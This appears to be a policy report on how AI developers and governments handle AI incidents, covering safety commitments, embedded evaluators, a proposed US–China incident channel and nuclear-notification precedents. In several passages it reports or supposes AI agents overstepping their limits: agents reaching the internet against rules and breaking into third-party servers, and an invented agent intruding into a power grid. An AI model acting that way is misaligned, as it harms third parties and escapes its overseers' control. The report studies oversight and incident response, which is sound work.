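In the Vanderbilt University case, agents exposed one user's access key. A rule requiring the developer to call the owner of an affected server would have covered the university but not the user, who needed to cancel the key. A broader principle, such as warning anyone who can still protect themselves, would have required the developer to try to warn the user as well. Other developers and governments could have used that principle to judge the developer's response, even though nobody had foreseen the problem.

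But a principle broad enough to cover unforeseen cases is too vague to make most breaches obvious. Larch could argue for weeks about whether somebody was still able to protect themselves, and q would fall. A published procedure therefore needs fixed deadlines for common cases, a stated principle for the rest, and someone outside the group to decide which applies.

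## Have leading developers kept and matched one another's commitments?

Since 2023, leading developers have matched many of one another's safety promises, in one case within a day, but have been less reliable about keeping them as first worded. None of the promises was a full procedure for responding to AI incidents, so the record is only indirect evidence of how developers would treat such a procedure.

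### Twenty signatures and twelve policies

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would adopt stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Other developers followed with similar policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

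The promise to publish a policy was the easiest to check, because anyone can look for the document. Judging how closely the twelve companies matched one another is harder. Eight of the policies set conditions for halting a model's development, and nine set conditions for halting its deployment. A company could therefore keep its Seoul promise with a much weaker policy than Anthropic's.

California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, so a higher count today would be weak evidence that companies follow one another's example. The law may also have led companies to write two frameworks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a charge by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework alongside its main policy, and that it contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company. If Calvin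 is right, the framework that California can enforce leaves out internal use, the setting in which OpenAI's agents got loose in 2026.

Anthropic had already departed from its first safety policy, published in 2023, in which it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did include capability thresholds for the fourth level. The reporter could compare the versions because Anthropic had kept the old ones online, with a marked-up copy showing the changes.

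### Two exchanges between rivals in 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the results of running its own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the other's tests. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic reported concerning behaviour in two OpenAI models, especially around misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well on some tests of resistance to jailbreaks.

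This is the clearest case of reciprocity in the record. Each company gave its rival something and could see immediately whether it got the same in return. But the stakes were low, since both had released newer models by the time they published.

Outsiders know much less about the information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in the same year. The Frontier Model Forum lists three kinds of information that its members share:

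- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that someone could exploit to compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks;
- threats, meaning attempts to get at or manipulate a model without authorisation;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking.

The incidents of 2026 do not fit neatly into these categories. An agent that breaks into a third party's server is not a threat to the model. A member could classify the agent's behaviour as a flaw or a capability of concern, but could also decide that neither quite applied.

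There is no public count of the warnings members have exchanged under this private agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI told the other members in May 2026 that its agents were reaching the internet against the rules. On 24 July, executives at other AI companies were still pressing for details of the Hugging Face attack. This suggests that they had not received enough information under the agreement, though some of them may not have worked for member companies.

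### A pause that depends on being ahead

In February 2026, Anthropic published the third version of its policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported at the time.

Suppose that Larch and its four main rivals all promise to pause when their safeguards are inadequate, but only while they are at least six months ahead of everyone else. At most one can be that far ahead, so at most one will pause, and if the top two are three months apart, none will. A pause could also end before the safeguards are ready. If Larch starts nine months ahead and its rivals keep up their pace, its promise lapses after three months.

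An offer to pause if others pause works differently, because Alder can accept it by pausing. Alder can do nothing about a condition on Larch's lead except fall further behind. (A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, describes a separate Anthropic pledge from June 2026 to slow down only if every rival did the same. The blogger predicted that Anthropic would never have to keep it, because one of the rivals would refuse.)

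The condition shows how much Anthropic is willing to give up to keep a promise on its own. A rival could have guessed this under the old wording, since nobody could force the company to pause. The new wording is weaker but probably closer to what the company would have done anyway.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is consistent with this. Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic was already ahead, and delaying a release is a smaller sacrifice than stopping development.

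Later in the year, Amodei set out Anthropic's general case against pausing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices than one that trails. Each of these arguments is reasonable for a single company, but every developer can make them. If each believes its rivals are less careful, each will conclude that its own pause would do harm.

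Most duties in an incident procedure burden a developer much less than a pause would. Larch doesn't lose its lead by calling Moor within two hours, so it shouldn't need a clause about competitors to promise that call. It might want such a clause for the Australians' 48-hour restriction on its agents, and would certainly want one if the restriction could last for months.

### Evaluators inside the companies

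Seven months after weakening its pause pledge, Anthropic asked the whole industry to slow down. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

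Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would "do the same", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, but neither is reported to have made the same commitment.

On 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, Anthropic announced its terms. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Earlier that week, Reuters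 had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

METR is the only evaluator at Anthropic with this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a narrower task and needs approval to publish. METR has also reported on how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches.

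OpenAI took longer and promised less. It signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall well short of employee-like access:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers.
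- METR is examining one large training run. It had proposed a broader survey and had also asked to analyse internal incidents.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to a report in The Information, OpenAI had considered buying the company.

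None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the first task on Amodei's list. Between 12 August and 10 September, an evaluator with that job could have seen that OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach but that nobody had told Services Australia.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired earlier in the autumn called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. They have a grievance, and OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason for the firings, readers can check the researchers' criticism against the terms of the agreements, which OpenAI published.

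It is also unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI moved first. Amodei made the first public promise, but OpenAI had already let evaluators in. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but could publish only a broad summary. METR then began work inside Anthropic on 12 August, according to Tech Trenches.

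### The White House Accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards.

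The controls are supposed to stop models from entering other people's systems, but none of the four layers is a duty to warn anyone when the controls fail.

The Accord had no published results by early December. On 3 December, the companies accepted deadlines for auditors and minimum controls. They also agreed to form an internal team and to announce by 31 December how they would implement their controls, but they would only "aim" to have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Outsiders will be able to check whether each company names an auditor. The auditor's independence will be harder to judge because, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports, there are no uniform rules and evaluators must negotiate with the companies they assess.

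The Accord may have made Altman's earlier pledge of 12 September easier to forget. According to thezvi, when OpenAI announced its four assessors, it said it was honoring the Accord and didn't mention the pledge. An auditor who checks a few controls satisfies the Accord but not the pledge. A shared procedure could create the same problem if developers used its duties as an excuse to abandon stricter promises, so it should state that those duties are a minimum.

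### Unmatched promises in November

Anthropic did not make its next steps conditional on its lead or its rivals. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic would delay further if the improvements weren't good enough by then. The company would also try waiting 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets this wait at 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer.

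OpenAI published a statement the same day saying it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than lose control of it. It asked other developers to make the same commitment, but set no threshold or timetable. By early December, no rival had publicly matched Anthropic's delay or its 14-day wait.

Outsiders can't check the delay directly because they never saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches raises this objection but accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since its share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. No statement with similar legal risk supports the 14-day wait.

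### Reciprocity or common pressure?

Altman's reply to Amodei looks like the reciprocity expected of companies that deal with each other repeatedly, but OpenAI might well have made a similar promise without Amodei's essay. Both companies were under the same pressures that week. The Hugging Face attack had happened two months earlier, a former Anthropic researcher had just accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and both were preparing to sell shares. Altman also said that pacing had been a major subject inside OpenAI for weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

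If each company had been granting access on the condition that the other did too, OpenAI's narrow agreements in November would have given Anthropic a reason to reduce METR's access. Anthropic hasn't announced a reduction, though only a few weeks have passed.

Amodei attributes matching to competition for staff rather than to a trade. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit, which would mislead the rivals about its importance. Even if Amodei is right, competition for staff mainly rewards practices that candidates can see, so it would do little to encourage confidential warnings to other developers.

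The explanations predict different things, so later events could help to separate them:

| If the main cause is | We should see |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity | A company cuts back after a rival lapses, even if the public never hears of the lapse |
| Public pressure | All the companies cut back as attention fades, whether or not a rival has lapsed |
| Expected regulation | Commitments follow the prospects of bills, and companies outside the law's reach don't copy them |
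| Stock-market plans | A company's commitments weaken after it has sold its shares |

Anthropic announced the training delay 11 days after its shares began trading on 19 November, so its promises didn't stop with the listing. This is only weak evidence against the last explanation, because a listed company still has reason to protect its share price. A better test would be whether Anthropic delays again if the improvements aren't ready in January, when a delay would cost it more. Testing for reciprocity requires an observer who can see private lapses, such as an embedded evaluator or the Forum's staff.

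The evidence so far suggests that developers made their September commitments more because they were under the same pressure than because they were matching one another. This is less encouraging for a shared procedure, which would also have to work in years when there is little pressure.

### Which promises can be shown to have been kept?

| Commitment | Form | Who moved first | Who followed | Kept? |
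|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policies | Public texts | Anthropic, September 2023 | Twelve companies in all by December 2025 | Publication yes, by most; contents have changed |
| Sharing among Forum members | Private agreement, public categories | Members together, 2025 | Not applicable | Unknown |
| Testing each other's models | Private arrangement, public results | OpenAI and Anthropic together, August 2025 | Not applicable | Yes |
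| Pausing without adequate safeguards | Public text | Anthropic | Eight of the twelve policies had conditions for halting development | Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Public pledges, contracts partly described | Anthropic, 12 September 2026 | OpenAI, the same day | Largely by Anthropic with METR; partly by OpenAI |
| White House Accord | Public text | Six companies together, 29 September 2026 | Not applicable | First deadline is 31 December |
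| Training delay and 14-day wait | Public statement | Anthropic, 30 November 2026 | Nobody so far | Outsiders can't check |

Developers can be shown to have kept two kinds of promise, to publish a safety policy and to test a rival's models, because both left a record that anyone could read. All the known failures also involve public promises, but this doesn't mean companies keep private ones better, because nobody outside the Forum would know if its members had stopped sending warnings.

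Publication can also change what a company will publicly support. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional staff a draft bill that would, among other things, have overridden state rules on incident reporting. After the full text leaked, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part, according to Tech Trenches. By 30 November, Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also argued that one company backing out of voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

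The Forum could make its agreement easier to judge without revealing secrets. Each year, it could publish how many warnings members sent, how many members sent at least one, and how long they took to send them after discovering the problem.

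## Can the United States and China agree on a procedure for AI incidents?

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. By late November, neither was known to have published any rules for using it. They can probably agree on a narrow procedure for sending warnings, because both say they want to avoid misunderstandings and a warning requires the sender to give up fairly little. They are much less likely to agree on rules that limit what either country may build.

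### Two versions of one sentence

The agreement came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own account, with a single sentence on the channel. The White House's text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), describes "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a channel for "AI incidents".

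Both governments also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House said the two countries had established it and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese ministry said they had agreed to establish it, with the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the ministry did not mention this.

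These differences do little harm in a summit announcement but would be harmful in an emergency. A duty officer in Beijing who received notice of an "SI incident" might think that a machine with superhuman abilities had escaped. A single text agreed in both languages would prevent this misunderstanding.

Karson and Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that China's foreign ministry had already announced a dialogue after the leaders met in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the two countries would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, probably within four to eight weeks. Neither government mentioned the protocol in its September text.

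### What Bessent and the Shenzhen meeting added

Bessent described the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They would use a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. Neither September text included the word "serious", which could exclude near-misses.

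The dialogue itself may not have been running yet. More than six weeks after the White House said the two countries had established it, Bessent said they were still doing so, according to *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but announced no major breakthrough. The Chinese ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether the leaders' conversation was the exchange promised for November or whether officials met separately.

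The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference, but *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) gives no details. The Shenzhen talks therefore produced an oral understanding about military AI but no procedure for reporting incidents.

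### What the governments have left open

Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. He also asked who the contact would be on each side. The governments have not answered either question in public.

The most detailed public proposal comes from Karson and Koh at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They published their recommendations, which they call provisional, before the September agreement. The table compares the recommendations with what the governments have said.

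| Question | The governments, in public | Karson and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | Not defined; Bessent says "serious" incidents | Malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| Who sits at each end? | Not stated | Possibly the two foreign ministries, each with a technical agency |
| How soon must a side call or answer? | Not stated | Notices are voluntary, with no deadline |
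| What may they share? | Not stated for incidents | Technical facts about the incident, without intelligence or accusations |
| Do companies take part? | Not stated | Not directly; CAISI already deals with the main US developers |
| Can outsiders read the rules? | Not stated | Both governments formally recognise the channel; no call to publish its rules |

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could lead for the United States, with technical support from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now called CAISSI). For China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military channels are more likely to close when relations worsen. They also want the procedure to exclude clearly hostile acts that investigators have attributed to a state, and to concentrate on dangers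 both countries share, such as theft by criminals or loss of control.

Excluding incidents that a state intended makes the channel easier to accept, but how well the exclusion works depends on how officials treat uncertain cases. A message would help most in the first hours, when the recipient usually can't tell whether an intrusion is hostile. The procedure should therefore cover an incident until there is good evidence that a state intended it.

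### Where the proposals overlap

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank Chatham House, is more pessimistic about what governments can agree on in advance. It argues that agreement may require a crisis, because the United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry by treaty and China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training. It recommends that governments prepare agreements to adopt quickly after a disaster. It also recommends powers to act when predefined conditions are met, protocols for shutting models down, and back-channels between diplomats and between technical experts.

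The September agreement suggests that the two countries can set up a modest channel without a catastrophe happening first, although the agreement followed a summer of break-ins. It is also consistent with the view that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas.

A November 2025 paper that draws on Chinese standards divides emergency response into four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. A bilateral channel would mainly serve warning and response. Each country would still handle prevention itself unless the dialogue on testing methods led to a firmer agreement.

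These proposals all favour preparing before an emergency, but they differ on what should trigger a response. A warning phase begins before any harm occurs. Karson and Koh would also count danger alone, but only if it calls for a large-scale response. The definition in Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, covers much smaller events, including infringements of rights and loss of property, but requires that the harm has occurred. If Washington used Karson and Koh's definition and Beijing used Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's, an agent that was close to disabling a power station would be an incident in Washington but not yet in Beijing. A leak of a few thousand people's records might be an incident only in Beijing.

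There is more agreement on content. Karson and Koh want technical facts that specialists can assess, and Wilkinson and colleagues want specialists in both countries to know one another before an incident. Openness gets much less attention. Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers to be democratically accountable, but a back-channel is meant to be private.

### An American agent in a Chinese power grid

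Suppose Larch, the invented developer in California, is testing an agent, and the agent gets into the control network of Fen, an imaginary electricity company in Wuhan. Fen's engineers see an intruder copying passwords for substations, and the traffic comes from American servers. The American and Chinese navies have been in a dispute all week. Officials in Beijing have to decide whether the intrusion is the start of an attack.

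Larch stops the agent and tells Washington, which sends a message through the channel. The message should start with details that Fen can check against its own records, such as the times of entry, the addresses the traffic came from, and the accounts the agent used. These details show that the sender knows about the intrusion, but not that it was unintended, since an attacker would know them too. Saying that it was an accident would achieve very little, because an attacker would say the same.

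To be believed on that point, Washington would have to disclose information that an attacker would want to keep secret. It could list every password the agent copied and every machine it reached, and explain the flaw that let it in. Fen could then lock the agent out without trusting anyone. Washington should also state when Larch stopped the agent, so that Fen can confirm that the traffic ended then, and ask Fen to keep its logs. The message should include a named technical contact and a time for the next message, but it can leave out the cause for now.

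Chinese officials might still suspect that the United States had admitted to one intrusion to hide another, and a single notice can't rule that out. They would have better reason to believe this notice if twenty earlier ones had all turned out to be accurate and complete.

The US government would have its own worries about sending the message. It would reveal to the Chinese government what an American model can do to a power grid and how Larch's safeguards failed. If the flaw were in widely used software, American intelligence agencies might have wanted to keep it secret. Larch's lawyers might ask whether describing the model to a Chinese agency required an export licence. The Chinese government could also publish the message and present it as a confession.

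Beijing would worry about its reply, because confirming the details would show how much Fen's engineers had noticed and perhaps how the network was laid out. The procedure could therefore let the recipient acknowledge a notice without commenting on it. Both sides could also agree that sending a notice is not an admission of hostile intent and that neither will publish one without asking the other, though the rule itself could be public.

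Suppose the agent belongs to a Chinese developer and the victim is an American water company. The Chinese government may not know about the intrusion, because China's reporting measures put the duty on whoever runs the damaged network. The US government has the same problem with American developers, since no general federal law requires them to report AI incidents. Karson and Koh accept that poor information at home could cause confusion, but argue that waiting for mature reporting systems may take too long. That seems right, provided each government at least tells its own developers whom to call, since a channel between two ministries is of little use if the engineer who stopped the agent doesn't know it exists.

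The agent might also be a copy of a Chinese open-weight model that an unknown person is running on his own machine. Beijing could then truthfully say only that it didn't know who was responsible. The procedure needs a standard way to say this, or officials in Washington may take the answer as evasion. They may already be inclined to do so, since Frudd reports that Bessent said in his CNBC interview that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". The agents that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare in 2026 were American, so he may have meant deliberate attacks.

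### A trigger that fits the danger

The Fen case would probably meet Karson and Koh's definition, because damage to a power grid endangers lives. An agent that copied a few harmless tables from a defence ministry's website would not meet it, although officials might be just as likely to mistake the copying for espionage. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if agents entered sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

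For the United States and China, the better trigger for a notice is an AI agent from one country entering the other's government systems or critical infrastructure, regardless of the damage it does. This would produce more notices, though nothing suggests that many of the organisations OpenAI notified in 2026 were in China. Officials could report urgent cases immediately and minor ones in a weekly message, which would also give both sides a reason to use the channel regularly.

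### Calls that nobody answered

Earlier crisis lines between the two countries have a poor record. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered, according to Karson and Koh. The same happened in 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan.

The two militaries also have a Defense Telephone Link, but setting up a call requires 48 hours' notice, and Larch's agent could be in Fen's network all that time. China left the line unused, without formally suspending it, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022 and when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. But after Pelosi's visit, China cancelled several related military talks, and Karson and Koh say this made the line effectively unusable.

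Chinese leaders may have stayed silent to show their anger, or because they had not yet agreed on what to say. Better equipment would not have solved this, and a new line for AI incidents could fail for the same reasons.

Karson and Koh propose using the channel regularly for matters that aren't emergencies. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise call for a "habit of talking". Regular use would keep the contact details current and help the people at each end learn what a normal message looks like. They might also be more willing to answer a call if most earlier calls had been about routine matters.

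Regular contact helps less when leaders decide not to answer. In 2022, China cancelled regular military talks to punish Washington. A frequently used AI channel would give each side one more thing to cut off. Using civilian staff and keeping the subject technical may reduce this risk but can't remove it, because the same leaders control both civilian and military agencies.

A warning about an AI incident can be useful even if the other government never replies. In the calls of 1999 and 2001, Washington wanted a conversation, which needs two willing parties. If Washington sends Beijing a written list of stolen passwords, Fen can cancel them without a reply from Beijing. The procedure should therefore treat a notice as delivered when it arrives, and oblige the recipient to pass it to the affected company. If the procedure required talks before either side shared technical details, a warning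 would also need two willing parties.

### What the politics allows

Both leaders have made statements that support a narrow procedure. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI", in Xinhua's words as quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But in Shenzhen he had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. A voluntary warning system between the two governments can be consistent with both of Trump's statements, especially if it is not described as regulation.

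Neither government has offered to slow down. The dialogue Bessent described includes no commitment to do so, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), and Wilkinson and colleagues write that both countries seek economic and security advantages from faster innovation. A procedure would therefore almost certainly fail if it let one government pause the other's training runs, as Australia could briefly restrict Larch's agents in the earlier example. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan also thinks Trump is more willing to talk because Trump believes the United States is ahead. If so, Trump's interest could fade as China catches up.

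The dispute over computer chips is a more immediate threat. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The leaders still pledged to cooperate on AI that week, which suggests that the idea of a channel can survive a dispute. No working channel exists yet, so its ability to survive one is untested.

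China could also ask for looser chip controls in return for taking part. Karson and Koh say it has sought concessions for joining earlier mechanisms. They think the best protection against this is for both governments to see roughly the same danger. If each side expects to need the other's warnings, neither gains much by withholding cooperation to win concessions. Karson and Koh find some evidence that the two governments do see a similar danger. Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model appears to have changed the Trump administration's view of frontier AI, and it worried Chinese specialists. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

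The channel also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Bessent said in his speech that the two countries' leaders had never met so often in a single year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office, and an understanding that rests on their friendship could disappear when he leaves. A written procedure with named offices would at least give his successor's staff something to follow.

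Publishing most of that procedure would reveal very little. Larch and Fen would have to gather the facts for a notice, and they could do it faster if they already knew what it must contain. Other governments could copy the form. A purely bilateral channel would not help Services Australia. Karson and Koh want to start with two countries to keep the negotiations simple, but they leave room for others to join later.

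Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make progress there without a treaty by naming an office on each side and setting a date for a first test message.

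## How did other fields come to write and publish shared procedures?

Other fields mostly wrote their shared procedures after a serious failure, sometimes from existing drafts. They usually published the rules but kept at least the early details of each incident confidential. Compliance has been best where the other parties could see who was responsible, or where admitting fault brought little penalty. The six fields below differ in how many parties had to agree, how hostile those parties were to one another, and how much they made public.

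### Nuclear power: a treaty in five months

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted it only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted a treaty on notifying one another of such accidents on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. They moved this quickly partly because the agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in January 1985. The treaty has 136 parties, four of them international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

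The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) is publicly available. It requires a government to "forthwith" notify the states that a release may affect, giving the nature, time and location of the accident. The government then sends whatever details it has, including the "assumed or established cause", and adds to them as it learns more, so it doesn't have to finish an analysis before giving notice. Unlike the American state laws on AI incidents, the treaty also puts duties on the recipient, the IAEA. The IAEA must pass the first notice on to other governments forthwith, and it keeps a list of national contact points that have to be available at all times.

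The treaty has two weaknesses. It requires action "forthwith" rather than within a set number of hours, and a government can opt out of both arbitration and the International Court of Justice when it joins.

Those weaknesses mattered in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected small amounts of ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that forms in nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked 43 European governments for data and possible sources. It circulated the results internally on 13 October, and somebody later leaked them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency's report, quoted by Safecast, concluded that nobody could locate the release without "factual reporting from a State of the origin".

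No state said where the radioactive ruthenium released in 2017 came from. According to ENSREG's *2017*, a statement by the group of European nuclear regulators, the most plausible origin was between the Volga and the Urals. An international commission set up by a Russian institute met twice in 2018 without agreeing on a source, and the Russian regulator gave no positive answer when the Europeans asked about taking measurements on site. A later study pointed to Mayak, a fuel reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, as the most likely source. World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* reports that Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, has always maintained that no incident occurred. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* reports that Mayak also denied responsibility.

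It isn't certain that anyone broke the treaty. The duty applies only when a release could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state, and the amounts that reached Europe were small. But the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether the duty applies, and in 2017 the others had no way to make it explain its decision. Publishing the rule didn't help much, because the dispute was about facts that only that state had.

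AI incidents are harder to trace than the ruthenium release. Instruments in other countries detected the ruthenium, and scientists could use wind patterns to estimate where it came from. An AI agent that copies files from a ministry may leave no trace that the ministry notices, let alone one that neighbouring countries can measure. A notification treaty for AI would therefore rely even more on the honesty of the country where the incident began.

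### A private club of reactor owners

The Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, seven years before Chernobyl. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months. They were planning it by August, two months before the presidential commission on the accident reported. Roger Mattson, an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recorded in a note the expectation that utilities would have to take part in INPO to join the industry's mutual insurance plan.

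INPO works almost entirely in private. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, found that INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months and warned the other utilities about faults they might share. INPO had no legal authority and relied on peer pressure. The public could not read the evaluations or the warnings. The regulator's inspectors had to read the evaluations at the plant, but could not take them away or base regulatory action on them.

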